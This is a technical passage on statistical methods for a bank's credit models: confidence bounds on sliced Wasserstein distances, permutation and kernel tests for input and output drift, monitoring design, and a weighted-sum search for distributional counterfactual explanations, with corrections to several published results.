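Manole and colleagues therefore also use a band based on the relative Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality, which narrows towards the ends:

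$$|\hat F(x)-F(x)|\le\nu\sqrt{\hat F(x)(1-\hat F(x))},\qquad \nu=\sqrt{\tfrac{16}{n}\big[\log(16/\alpha)+\log(2n+1)\big]}.$$

In theory, this band lets the bank trim a much smaller share as the sample grows, of order (log n)/n instead of 1/√n. But its constants are large. With 1,000 applicants and α = 0.1, the band places the population median between the 29% and 71% points of the sample, a range almost five times as wide as before. With a million applicants, it is useful at extreme levels. It places the population's 0.1% point between the sample's 0.06% and 0.17% points, while the constant-width band gives no lower limit there.

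Some trimming is still necessary. F̂ is zero below the smallest observation, so the printed inequality allows no error there, although the population can have mass there. Manole and colleagues rarely saw this band improve on the simpler one in their simulations, and they left it out of their reported comparison.

### From one direction to all of them

For the inputs, the bank draws N random directions and computes a limit on the distance along each. All N limits have to hold together, so Manole and colleagues compute each at error level α/N, which is the Bonferroni correction. The half-width becomes √(log(4N/α)/2n). With 1,000 applicants, it rises from 0.043 for one direction to 0.062 for 50 and 0.080 for 10,000. It grows slowly because N appears only inside a logarithm.

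A single band that holds for every direction at once would widen as the number of features grows. The correction avoids this because the sliced Wasserstein distance (SW) is only an average over directions.

Even so, the limits are wide for small distances. Suppose 25 independent, standardised features are normally distributed, and the bank uses 50 directions, δ = 0.1 and α = 0.1. If the two samples are identical, the limit on the trimmed SW_2² is still about 0.18 with 1,000 applicants and 0.017 with 10,000. A rise of one standard deviation in one feature gives an SW_2² of 0.04, so with 1,000 applicants the bank can't rule out a value more than four times as large.

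The average of the N limits covers the average distance along the drawn directions. To cover SW itself, the bank has to allow for the directions it didn't draw. Manole and colleagues add M_N/√N to the limit on SW_p^p, where M_N is any sequence that grows with N. The interval then covers the trimmed SW with probability at least

$$1-\alpha-\frac{bc}{M_N^2\,\delta^p},$$

where b bounds a moment of order 2p of the features and c depends only on p. They don't give a value for c, so the bank can't compute this probability.

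Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of independent bounded quantities, gives explicit numbers. Let R bound the range of the projected data in every direction, so that each squared distance lies between 0 and R². With probability at least 1 − η, the average over all directions exceeds the average over N random ones by at most

$$R^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{2N}}.$$

With 50 directions and η = 0.05, the allowance is 0.17R². The failure probabilities α and η add up, so the final upper bound holds with probability at least 1 − α − η. The bank must draw the directions without looking at the data.

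An allowance of 0.17R² can be useless. If the bank scales 25 features to lie between 0 and 1, the longest diagonal of the cube is √25 = 5, so R² is 25 and the allowance is 4.3. But W_2² is at most 25, and SW_2² is at most W_2²/25, so SW_2² can't exceed 1. Reducing the allowance to 0.05 takes about 374,000 directions. That would take about 13 seconds at a billion steps a second, using the earlier count of 35,000 steps per direction for 1,000 applicants.

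Choosing directions in perpendicular sets of d reduces the allowance. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distances along the directions in a set add up to at most W_2², so their average lies between 0 and R²/d. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to these averages instead of to single directions divides the allowance by √d for the same total number of directions. In the example, 600 sets of 25, or 15,000 directions, are enough for 0.05. With trimming, the bound on each set's average and the allowance both rise by a factor of 1/(1 − 2δ).

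The bank could also fix the directions in advance and certify only the average distance along them. The Bonferroni limits then need no allowance, but the bank learns nothing about other directions.

### A published certificate and its repairs

Cao and colleagues adapted these intervals to certify counterfactual populations. Their theorem for the outputs, where Q* is the target, is that with probability at least 1 − α/2

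$$W_2^2(b\#P,Q^*)\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-2\delta}\int_\delta^{1-\delta}D(u)\,du.$$

For the inputs, they average the same expression over random directions. They cite Manole and colleagues as the source, but the printed version of the result differs from the original in several ways and is incorrect.

The theorem bounds the untrimmed distance by an integral that leaves out the tails. Suppose the target is a score of 0 for everyone, while the model gives 4% of the population a score of 1 and the rest 0. The bank has 1,000 outputs and uses δ = 0.1 and β = 0.043, so the highest level the bands reach is 0.943. Unless more than 5.7% of the sample scores 1, D(u) is zero at every level in the integral, and the printed bound is zero too. This happens in over 99% of samples, even though W_2² is 0.04. The bank can fix this by certifying the trimmed distance instead. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, it can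 also keep the untrimmed distance and integrate over all levels, with the bands cut off at 0 and 1.

The formula integrates D when it should integrate D². The proof includes the instruction to square D, but the printed formula omits it. For gaps below 1, D is larger than D², so the mistake only loosens the limit. In the example where every score rises by 0.2, the printed limit for 1,000 applicants is 0.27 and the squared one is 0.072, while the true W_2² is 0.04. For gaps above 1, the printed limit is too small. For example, if a model that predicts losses in thousands of dollars outputs 0 every time and every target value is 3, the printed limit is 3 but W_2² is 9. Standardised inputs can easily differ by more than 1 along some direction, so this error can also affect the input certificate.

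The stated probability of 1 − α/2 also appears to be too high. Each of the two bands fails with probability up to α/2, so the proof supports only 1 − α when the bank samples both the outputs and the target. Cao and colleagues count only the chance that the two upper limits fail, α/4 each, but D also uses the two lower limits.

With α = 0.1 and large samples from continuous populations, each band fails almost exactly 5% of the time, so two independent bands both hold in 0.95² = 90.25% of cases rather than the stated 95%. The proof therefore fails, but the bound may still hold with 95% probability, because it averages over quantile levels and can stay above the true distance when a band fails at a few of them. To restore the 95% guarantee, the bank can replace log(4/α) with log(8/α), which widens the bands by 9%. If the bank knows the target distribution exactly, only one band can fail and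 the stated 95% is correct.

Cao and colleagues set α to 0.1 in their experiments. They require the input and output limits to each hold with 95% probability, so both should hold together with probability at least 90%. By the corrected count, the proof supports only 80% when all the distributions are estimated from samples.

The input limit also lacks an allowance for the undrawn directions. Cao and colleagues say in a footnote that a finite-sample version needs one, but they describe it as inversely proportional to N, whereas the allowance in the original shrinks more slowly than 1/√N. Suppose one of 25 features shifts and the bank has so many applicants that its bands have almost no width. After the formula is squared, the average over 50 random directions falls below the true SW_2² about half the time, and in those cases the limit fails. The Hoeffding allowance covers this error.

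For outputs between 0 and 1, the repaired limit at the stated level of 1 − α/2 is

$$W_2^2(b\#P,Q^*)\le\int_0^1D(u)^2\,du,\qquad \beta_n=\sqrt{\frac{\log(8/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

with the bands cut off at 0 and 1. It can be large for small samples. In the German Credit example, suppose the target is exactly 0.1 for everyone and all 100 outputs equal 0.1. Even with the narrower band for a known target, β is 0.136, so the bank can't exclude that 13.6% of the population scores 1. The limit on W_2² is then 0.11, although the sample matches the target perfectly.

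### Bootstrap and central-limit intervals

A bank can get shorter intervals if it accepts a probability that is right only for large samples. The bootstrap draws n applicants with replacement from each sample, recomputes the distance, and repeats this many times. It then uses the differences between the recomputed distances and the original estimate in place of the unknown differences between the estimate and the population distance. A central-limit interval instead treats the estimate as normally distributed, with a standard error computed from the data.

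Manole and colleagues proved that both approaches work for the trimmed SW_p^p with p above 1, if the densities of the projected populations stay above some positive level throughout the middle of the distribution. Xi and Niles-Weed, in *Distributional Convergence of the Sliced Wasserstein Process*, proved a central limit theorem for the untrimmed distance. The theorem requires the populations to be bounded and, in every direction, at least one of the two projected populations to fill an interval without gaps.

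They illustrate it by comparing points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 with points spread evenly over the same sphere moved by (1, 1, 1). The population SW_2² is 1. They put the limiting variance at about 0.83, although the integral they give equals 8/9, or about 0.89. With 500 points from each sphere, an estimate of 1 would give a 95% upper limit of 1.07. The quantile bands with 100 directions and α = 0.05 would give an upper limit of 1.80, before any allowance for directions that were not drawn. In simulations with 50, 100 and 500 points, the distribution of the estimates got closer to normal as the sample size increased.

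The central-limit interval fails when the two populations are equal or nearly so, because its standard error shrinks to zero with the distance while the bias of the estimate does not. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, every score rises by 0.01, and the bank has 100 applicants each year. The true W_2² is 0.0001 and the central-limit standard error is 0.00065, but the estimate averages 0.0022, so a typical estimate is more than three standard errors too high. An upward bias is on the safe side if only an upper limit is needed, but the theorem no longer guarantees the stated probability.

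Both methods can also fail when scores cluster at a few values, as they do for a decision tree with few leaves. Manole and colleagues tested such a case. One population had slightly more than half its mass at 2 and the rest at 4, and the other had half at 2 and half at 5. If the first sample has more mass at 2 than the second, the excess has to move to 5, a squared distance of 9. If it has less, mass has to move from 4 to 2, a squared distance of 4. The transport distance therefore has a kink where the two shares at 2 are equal, and the true difference in shares was small enough that sampling error could put the estimate on either side of the kink. The estimate's error therefore isn't normally distributed, and the bootstrap intervals contained the true distance too rarely.

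For W_1, Xi and Niles-Weed also require the transport potential to be unique in every direction. This condition can fail if the two cumulative distribution functions coincide over some range of scores, for example because the change affected only high-risk applicants.

Drawing fewer than n applicants in each resample can restore validity in theory, but the bank then has to choose how many to draw. Xi and Niles-Weed tried it on the two spheres with 1,000 points each. Full resamples of 1,000 matched the actual distribution better than resamples of about 178 or 32. The spheres meet the conditions for the ordinary bootstrap, so this result doesn't show which size is best when those conditions fail.

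The max-sliced distance needs its own methods. Xi and Niles-Weed show that the limiting distribution may not be normal when several directions attain the maximum. *Two-Sample Distribution Tests in High Dimensions via Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distance and Bootstrapping*, by Hu and Lin, develops a bootstrap for the null case that also gives simultaneous confidence intervals.

Manole and colleagues compared the bootstrap with the quantile bands on five pairs of populations, with 600 to 1,500 observations per sample and 100 repetitions at each size. They set α to 0.05 and δ to 0.1, and used 500 directions for the populations with more than one dimension. When the populations were clearly apart and had smooth projections, the bootstrap reached its stated coverage with much shorter intervals than the quantile bands. In one such case with 600 observations, the quantile-band interval still included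 zero in some of the 100 repetitions. The bands' half-width in that case was 0.094, just under the trimmed share of 0.1. When the true distance was close to zero, the bootstrap intervals contained it less often than their stated coverage. The study measured the coverage of two-sided intervals, so the results don't show how often the upper limit was too low. The quantile bands were faster to compute because they need no resampling.

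Their hybrid interval combines the two methods. The bank computes both intervals at level 1 − α/2, then uses the quantile-band interval if it contains zero and the bootstrap interval otherwise. For large samples, the hybrid has the right coverage even when the populations are equal. However, it still requires the smoothness conditions and, like the bootstrap, it failed on the clustered populations.

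A hybrid is little help to a bank that wants to certify closeness. When the two years are nearly the same, the quantile-band interval usually contains zero, so the bank still gets that interval, slightly widened because each method may use only half of α.

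## Testing whether a deployed model's inputs or outputs have shifted

An upper confidence limit bounds how large a shift could be, while a test checks whether there is any shift. A bank that monitors a deployed model usually needs both, because a test can miss a large shift in a small sample and detect a trivial one in a large sample.

### Detecting a shift and ruling one out

A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that both samples come from the same population. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. If the bank raises an alarm whenever the p-value is at most 0.05, it will raise a false alarm in at most 5% of checks where nothing has changed.

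Suppose a model gives only two scores, 0.2 and 0.8, and the bank tolerates a W_1 of 0.05. W_1 is then 0.6 times the change in the share of applicants who score 0.8.

| | 100 applicants a year | 100,000 applicants a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share scoring 0.8 | 20%, then 30% | 20%, then 21% |
| Estimated W_1 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| p-value | 0.14 | below 0.0000001 |
| 90% upper limit on W_1 | 0.33 | 0.015 |

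The test does not detect a shift with 100 applicants a year, although the estimated distance is above the tolerance and the population distance could be as high as 0.33. With 100,000 applicants a year, the test clearly detects a shift, but the bank can still certify that the population distance is below the tolerance.

Liu and Gandy (2026) point out in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that a test of whether two distributions are equal may fail to reject simply because it lacks power, and that with enough data it will always reject, because no two real populations are exactly alike. Equivalence testing therefore reverses the hypotheses, so that the null hypothesis is a distance of at least some margin θ and rejecting it is evidence of closeness. The bank's certificate is a test of this kind. If the true distance is θ or more, the bank certifies wrongly only when its upper limit falls below that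 distance, which happens with probability at most α.

Liu and Gandy build tests on MMD and a related kernel measure. The version based on a normal approximation certified closeness too often when the margin was small, for much the same reason that central-limit intervals fail near zero. Their bootstrap version controlled this error but had less power. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025) cites work from 2007 that used the Wasserstein distance W_2 to test whether two groups' responses were close, partly because W_2 approximates the measures in US drug-approval guidelines when responses are normally distributed.

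Even in large samples, a test may not detect a very small shift. In *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) study a Wasserstein test on m new cases. They prove that if the shift shrinks faster than 1/√m, the test eventually raises an alarm no more often than its false-alarm rate. Their claim that no other test could do better is too broad. If every score was exactly 0.5 last year and exactly 0.5001 this year, a test that looked for values other than 0.5 would detect the change immediately.

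### The permutation test

Splitting last year's applicants in half only estimates how large SW tends to be when nothing has changed. A permutation test uses both years' applicants and gives an exact guarantee:

1. Draw N random directions and keep them for the whole test.
2. Compute SW_p^p between the two samples along these directions, and call it T₀.
3. Pool the records of both years, shuffle them, and deal them out again into two groups of the original sizes.
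4. Compute SW_p^p between the two new groups.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are B shuffled values, T₁ to T_B.
6. Compute the p-value below, and raise an alarm if it is at most α.

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{k\ge 1:\ T_k\ge T_0\}}{B+1}$$

If both samples come from the same population and the records are independent, every arrangement of the pooled records is equally likely. The real arrangement is then one more random shuffle, so T₀ is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values, and the chance that it falls in the top fraction α is at most α. This holds for any population, number of features, sample size and statistic. Ties can only lower the false-alarm rate.

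The 1 in the numerator counts the real arrangement. With 19 shuffles and no shift, T₀ is the largest of the 20 values 5% of the time. When it is, the formula gives a p-value of 0.05. Without the 1, it would give an impossible p-value of 0.

Instead of shuffling the toy bank's eight scores, we can check all 70 ways to divide them into two groups of four. In 54 of them, W_1 is at least the observed 0.15. The p-value is 54/70, or about 0.77, so the test gives no evidence of a shift.

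Shuffling takes little compute because the program can sort the pooled records once along each direction and then change only their labels. With 1,000 applicants a year, 25 features, 100 directions and 199 shuffles, the whole test takes about 47 million steps, or a twentieth of a second at a billion steps a second.

### How small a shift the test can detect

Tran and Schreuder (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, analysed this test for populations inside a ball of radius D. They proved that it detects a shift with probability at least 1 − β if

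$$SW_p^p(P,Q)\ \ge\ \frac{C}{\sqrt{\min(N,n)}},$$

where n is the smaller sample size and C depends on D, p, α, β and B. The number of directions has to grow with the sample, or it will limit the power. With enough directions, the smallest detectable SW_p^p shrinks as n^(−1/2), and they showed that no test can achieve a better rate over all bounded populations. For p = 2, a hundred times as many applicants lower the detectable SW_2² by a factor of 10, but SW_2 itself by only about 3.2.

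Kernel tests achieve the same rate when the shift is measured in MMD. The two kinds of test can still detect different shifts, because a given shift can be large in one measure and small in the other.

The constant makes the guarantee too weak for planning a sample size. One step in the proof bounds the average shuffled distance by (4D)^p·√(2/n). For 25 features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, D is 2.5, so with p = 2 this bound is 141/√n. SW_2² can't exceed 1 for such features, but the bound alone stays above 1 until n passes 20,000. The experiments show that the test's actual power is much better than the guarantee suggests.

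Tran and Schreuder compared the test with MMD under three kernels and with a projected Wasserstein test, which learns three directions from half of the data. They used a 5% significance level and 200 shuffles, and repeated each comparison 150 times.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 2 of 60 normal features rises from 1 to 2.7 | Projected test best; SW close to MMD with Gaussian and Laplace kernels |
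| Points on a five-dimensional sphere against points filling the ball | Laplace MMD best; SW well ahead of Gaussian MMD and the projected test |
| Mean of 2 of 60 normal features rises by 0.6 | SW behind all three MMD tests |

SW also flagged a set of handwritten sixes in which 15% of the images were nines. The linear kernel compares only means, so it did well on the last row of the table and worst on the first two. SW had trouble with the last row because slicing spreads the shift over all 60 dimensions, which leaves an SW_2² of only 0.012. Using more directions raised its power there. With 50 records in each sample and no shift, the test gave false alarms in 4.8% to 5.0% of 2,000 repetitions.

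SW fell far behind only in the mean-shift experiment, and it doesn't require choosing a kernel. A bank that is mainly concerned about changes in the averages of a few features would do better with a test designed for means. Permutation would also control false alarms for the unsliced W, but *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) concludes that W converges too slowly to be suitable even in moderate dimensions.

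### Testing along the worst direction

The max-sliced distance keeps a shift in one feature at its full size. The permutation test remains valid for this distance if the bank searches for the best direction again in every shuffle. If the bank instead reuses the direction it found on the unshuffled samples, the observed difference will look unusually large even when nothing has changed.

The bootstrap test by Hu and Lin (2025) has the right false-alarm rate only for large samples, but it also gives simultaneous confidence intervals for the distances between projected distributions, such as those of single features. If the interval for income excludes zero and the others don't, the bank knows which feature to investigate without running 25 further tests.

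In a follow-up paper, *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests*, Hu and Lin (2026) write that tests of this kind can lose power by relying on a single projection dimension, and that resampling makes them slow. Their method learns the projection directions and trains a neural network on one part of the data, then compares the network's average output between the two samples on the rest. Because the network was not trained on the test records, the statistic is approximately normal when nothing has changed, whatever the population or the number of features, so the test needs no resampling. However, only part of the data is available for the test itself.

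### What testing the scores adds

If the two populations of applicants are the same, a fixed predictor gives them the same distribution of scores. So if the scores have shifted, the applicants have too, and an alarm from the output test is also valid evidence of a shift in the inputs. This holds only if the whole predictor stays fixed, including its preprocessing. If the bank starts filling in missing incomes differently, the scores can shift even though the applicants haven't.

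The converse fails because a predictor can ignore a change. For example, the earlier linear model uses only the first of 25 standardised features. We assume that the features are independent and normally distributed and that the bank has 100 applicants a year. Both tests use a 5% significance level.

| Change | Input SW_2² | Input test fires | Output test fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second feature rises by 2 | 0.16 | almost always | about 5% of the time |
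| First feature rises by 0.4 | 0.0064 | under 30% of the time | about 80% of the time |

Without any shift, the input SW_2² between samples of this size averages 0.055, with a standard deviation of about 0.006. A shift that adds 0.16 is unmistakable, but one that adds 0.0064 raises the distance by only about one standard deviation. The change is not diluted in this way in the scores, whose mean rises by 0.4, while the standard error of the difference between the two years is 0.14. The power figures are approximations based on the differences between sample means, which account for most of both distances when the change is a shift.

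The output test is therefore more powerful for changes that affect the model's outputs, but it cannot detect changes that don't. A bank that wants a total false-alarm rate of 5% can run each test at 2.5%.

An experiment by Caron and colleagues illustrates the limits of using a model's outputs to detect changed inputs, though it judged single images instead of populations. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits, then tested detectors on equal numbers of digits and clothing pictures. A detector based on the Wasserstein distance between the classifier's probabilities and a uniform distribution caught 75.8% of the clothing, with false alarms on 5.2% of the digits. An entropy-based detector did almost as well, with 75.4% and 5.6%. Both missed about a quarter of the clothing images, even though clothing and digits look very different.

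### Choosing the window and the reference

Monitoring compares a recent window of applicants with a reference sample. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that large windows can miss rapid drift, while small ones can miss gradual change. For example, if a one-week advertising campaign attracts applicants who score 0.1 higher than usual, the average score rises by 0.1 for that week but by less than 0.01 for the quarter.

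When drift is gradual, the choice of reference sample matters at least as much as the choice of window. Suppose the bank has 500 applicants a month, scores have a standard deviation of 0.23, and every score rises by 0.01 a month. If the bank compares each month with the one before, the change is smaller than its standard error of 0.015, so the bank may never notice the drift. If it compares scores after a year with those from the original month, it finds a rise of 0.12, about eight standard errors.

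A fixed reference also triggers alarms for ordinary seasonal changes. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) argues that perceived drift is a product of the chosen windows and not necessarily of the underlying process, and that in practice nobody can verify whether detected drift was real. In the paper's experiments, ordinary batch learning often did better than methods that adapt when a detector fires. This weighs against retraining a model automatically after each alarm, but less against inspecting the data when an alarm fires.

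### Repeated checks

If the bank tests every month at the 5% level and the checks are independent, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Twelve monthly checks of both inputs and outputs make 24 tests, so the Bonferroni correction sets each test's level at about 0.2%. With B shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 1/(B + 1), so each test needs at least 479 shuffles.

The correction reduces power. With 1,000 applicants in both the reference and the window and the same spread of scores, a single test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 0.03 in every score. At the 0.2% level, the rise has to be about 0.04 for the same chance of detection. Repeated certificates need a correction too. If 12 monthly upper limits on W_1 must all hold together with 90% probability, the margin for 1,000 applicants grows from 0.086 to 0.111.

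Bonferroni requires a fixed number of checks. To monitor without an end date, the bank can run check k at level 0.05/(k(k + 1)), since the sum of these levels never exceeds 0.05. But the level falls quickly, from 2.5% in the first month to 0.03% in the twelfth.

Designers of continuous monitors often aim instead for a long average run length, the expected time to a false alarm when nothing changes, and a short expected delay in detecting a real change, according to *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026). Independent monthly tests at 5% have an average run length of 20 months. Monthly tests that share one reference sample are not independent, because an unrepresentative reference can cause false alarms month after month. The Bonferroni guarantee still holds for these tests, but the 46% and 20-month figures no longer apply because they assume independence.

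Anytime-valid methods limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the bank checks. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) applies one to calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and outcomes, so the bank would need repayment data to use it. The method detected gradually expanding drift in 96.2% of runs, but with a mean delay of 1,919 steps.

### Dependent records

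The permutation argument fails if the records depend on one another. Suppose 1,000 applicants arrive each month through 50 car dealers, 20 from each, and in the extreme case all applicants from the same dealer have the same score. The sample then holds only as much information as 50 independent applicants. Even without a shift, W_1 is typically √20, or about 4.5, times as large as the shuffled values, so the test would give false alarms most of the time. Shuffling whole dealers instead of single applicants restores the guarantee, provided the dealers are independent and comparable between the two periods.

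Sliding windows cause a similar problem. If the bank moves a window of 1,000 applicants forward by 10 at a time, consecutive windows share 99% of their records, so one unusual group of applicants can keep the alarm on for a long time.

### Published alarm rates and delays

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran several common detectors on census records with 14 features for 30 simulated days. Each day's batch came from the reference data, so any alarm was false. With the usual threshold of 0.2, the Population Stability Index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 12.2 days with 150, and on 0.4 days with 250. For ten equal bins, sampling error alone adds about 9/n to the index for a batch of n records, which is 0.18 for 50 records, just below the threshold.

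The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions, gave false alarms on at most 0.4 of the 30 days. Singh writes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the published counts are identical with and without it. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would give a false alarm on about half of all days, so the "uncorrected" results probably include a correction already. MMD gave equally few false alarms, but it almost never detected an added shift of up to 20 years in people's ages. Singh did not test any Wasserstein detector.

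Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Change Point Detection with Adaptive Thresholding and Interpretability*, present a detector that splits a sliding window in half and computes the squared W_2 between the halves along many directions. It fits a gamma distribution to the values from recent windows and raises an alarm when the new average over directions exceeds a high quantile of that distribution. The quantile describes how distances vary between directions, not how the average varies between samples, so a 95% quantile doesn't mean a 5% false-alarm rate. Jacob and colleagues describe the threshold as a calibration rule without a finite-sample guarantee.

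They compared it with several methods, including an older Wasserstein detector with a fixed threshold. The table gives average false alarms per sequence and average delays in time steps.

| Data | Fixed threshold: false alarms | Fixed threshold: delay | Adaptive SW: false alarms | Adaptive SW: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office occupancy sensors | 11 | 129 | 4 | 52 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.4 | 6.2 | 0.13 | 11.8 |
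| Motion sensors (HASC) | 3.7 | 233 | 0.09 | 39 |
| Motion sensors (HAR) | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

The adaptive detector gave fewer false alarms on all four data sets, but it was slower on two and missed some real changes. On the HAR data, it scored 0.56 for how well the detected segments matched the true ones, compared with 0.82 for a kernel method. The occupancy result comes from a single sequence.

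A statistic simpler than a Wasserstein distance can be enough. *On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection* (2025) used cumulative sums to monitor the mean, the variance and a Wasserstein distance of the same anomaly scores. All three gave timely detection, and the paper describes the mean-based version in particular as highly accurate.

None of these experiments used loan applicants, and Jacob and colleagues chose each method's settings separately for each data set. A bank can get more relevant figures by replaying its own records from a period it considers stable through each detector and counting the false alarms. It can then add artificial shifts of the size it cares about and measure how long each detector takes to flag them.

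## Searching for an input population that gives a wanted output distribution

So far, each comparison has used two existing populations. A bank may also want to know which applicants would produce a particular distribution of scores, for example one in which nearly everyone is low-risk. No such population exists yet, so the bank has to construct one. If it considered only the scores, it could construct impossible applicants, such as 20-year-olds who have worked for forty years. It therefore also requires the counterfactual population to stay close to the factual one.

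In *Distributional Counterfactual Explanations With Optimal Transport*, Lei You, Lele Cao and colleagues call the result a distributional counterfactual explanation, because comparing the two populations shows what the model responds to. When they applied the method to the German Credit dataset, they found that, strangely, larger loans lowered their neural network's predicted risk for younger customers. They traced this to the training data, which contains many people aged 20 to 30 with small loans and a high-risk label. The network had apparently learned to associate small loans with high risk, when the real reason for the label was age.

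### Two tolerances and a weighted sum

Write P′ for the factual population, P for the counterfactual one and Q* for the target output distribution. Lei You and colleagues pose the problem as

$$\max_{P,\,\rho}\ \rho\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho\le\Pr\big[SW_2^2(P,P')<U_x\big],\quad \rho\le\Pr\big[W_2^2(b\#P,Q^*)<U_y\big],\quad \rho\ge 1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}.$$

U_x is the tolerance for the inputs and U_y is the tolerance for the outputs. The search looks for the population with the best chance of meeting each tolerance, and rejects any whose chance is below 1 − α/2 for either one. In practice, a population passes if its two upper confidence limits are at most U_x and U_y, respectively. The published formulas for these limits need the corrections described earlier.

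A yes-or-no check gives a search no direction to move in, so the algorithm minimises a weighted sum of the two estimated distances instead:

$$J_\eta=(1-\eta)\,C_x+\eta\,C_y.$$

C_x is the squared sliced distance between the altered sample and the original, and C_y is the squared W_2 distance between the altered sample's outputs and the target. Leaving the sample unchanged is optimal when η = 0, and the objective depends only on C_y when η = 1.

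Suppose the toy bank wants last year's four scores, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, to become 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Before any change, C_x is 0 and C_y is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09)/4 = 0.0375.

### The Discount algorithm

Lei You and colleagues' algorithm, Discount, works on a table with one row per applicant:

1. Copy the factual sample and add a little noise.
2. Along each random direction, sort both samples to find the best plan between the altered and the original applicants.
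3. Run the model on the altered applicants and sort the outputs to find the best plan between them and the target.
4. Compute the two upper confidence limits.
5. Choose the weight η from the gaps between these limits and their tolerances.
6. Hold both plans fixed and compute the gradient of J_η, which gives the direction in which J_η rises fastest as the features change.
7. Move every row a small step against the gradient, and bring any row that leaves the permitted region back into it.
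8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 until the rows hardly move. Return the altered sample if both limits are within their tolerances, and nothing otherwise.

The toy bank's riskiest applicant has features (0.9, 0.7) and a score of 0.8, which is 0.3 above its target. The slope of C_y in each feature is 2 × 0.3 × 0.5/4 = 0.075. With η = 1 and a step size of 1, the applicant moves to (0.825, 0.625) and scores 0.725. This step shrinks the gap between every applicant's score and target by a quarter, so C_y falls from 0.0375 to 0.0211, while C_x rises from 0 to at most 0.0023.

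Step 5 connects the search to the tolerances. In slides on the method, Lei You describes its aim as making the smaller of the two gaps as large as possible. *Counterfactual Explainers*, the documentation for the COLA software package, which includes Discount, gives the full rule. Let a be U_x minus the input limit, b be U_y minus the output limit, and [l, r] be the allowed range for η.

| Input limit | Output limit | Weight η |
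|---|---|---|
| Above U_x | Within U_y | l |
| Within U_x | Above U_y | r |
| Above U_x | Above U_y | l + (r − l)·b/(a + b) |
| Within U_x | Within U_y | l + (r − l)·a/(a + b) |

With COLA's default range of 0.15 to 1, η is 0.79 if the limits exceed their tolerances by 0.1 for the inputs and 0.3 for the outputs, so the outputs get most of the weight. If the limits are instead below their tolerances by the same amounts, η is 0.36, and the inputs get more weight than the outputs because their limit is closer to its tolerance.

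The rule compares a and b directly, although they are in different units. COLA's default tolerances are 0.4 for the inputs and 0.02 for the outputs. If each limit is at half its tolerance, a is 0.2 and b is 0.01, so η is 0.96 even though the inputs and outputs have used the same share of their tolerances. Dividing each gap by its tolerance first would remove this imbalance.

The range [l, r] also shrinks during the run. If η is in the upper half of the range, the algorithm raises l by a fraction κ of the range's length; otherwise it lowers r by the same amount. This makes the weight settle, but it can do so too early. In a run on cardiovascular data, the output limit stayed above its tolerance until iteration 57, which kept η at its maximum of 1. If l starts at 0.15 and κ is 0.05, l has reached 0.95 by then, and the inputs can get no more than 5% of the weight for the rest of the run. With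 κ = 0.01, l would have reached only 0.52.

A second version of the algorithm picks η from a fixed list and deletes each value after using it, until only one remains.

### Whether some weight always works

Lei You and colleagues state a theorem that if any sample meets both tolerances, there is a weight η* for which minimising J_η solves the constrained problem. Their proof assumes that the minimiser changes continuously with η. In general the minimiser can jump, and then the solutions the bank needs may not minimise J_η for any η.

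The reason is clear when every possible solution is plotted as a point whose coordinates are its two costs. Minimising a weighted sum of the costs means sliding a straight line towards the origin until it last touches a point, and a straight line can't reach into a dent in the boundary. If the whole trade-off curve bulges away from the origin, weighted sums find only its two end points, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) illustrates.

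Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The solution is x = π/6. Minimising cos x + c·sin x instead gives x = π/2 for every c below 1, which breaks the constraint, and x = 0 for every c above 1, which pushes sin x further below 0.5 than the constraint requires. At c = 1, the two end points tie.

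According to *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026), weighted sums can recover the whole trade-off curve if the achievable pairs of objective values, together with all worse pairs, form a convex set. For whole populations, this condition holds for any predictor. If two counterfactual populations are mixed half and half, averaging their transport plans gives a valid plan for the mixture, so the mixture's squared distance from P′ is at most the average of the two populations' squared distances. The mixture's output distribution is also the half-and-half mixture of the two output distributions, so the same argument applies to the distance from the target.

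This supports the theorem better than its own proof does, at least for population distances. With a sample of n rows, the mixing weight can change only in steps of 1/n, but the resulting error shrinks as n grows. However, a suitable weight may not help the bank much.

One reason is that different choices can tie. Suppose 100 applicants all have the value 0 for a single feature, the model's score jumps from 0 to 1 when the feature reaches 1, and the target is a score of 1 for everyone. Moving m applicants to 1 gives C_x = m/100 and C_y = 1 − m/100. If both tolerances are 0.6 and we ignore sampling error, any m from 40 to 60 is acceptable. But the best choice is to move nobody when the weight is below 1/2 and everybody when it is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, all 101 choices of m tie, including the unacceptable ones.

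Such ties disappear when applicants are at different distances from the threshold. If those distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, moving the share s of applicants nearest the threshold gives C_x = s³/3 and C_y = 1 − s. The best share is then s = √(η/(1 − η)), which is one half when the weight η is 0.2.

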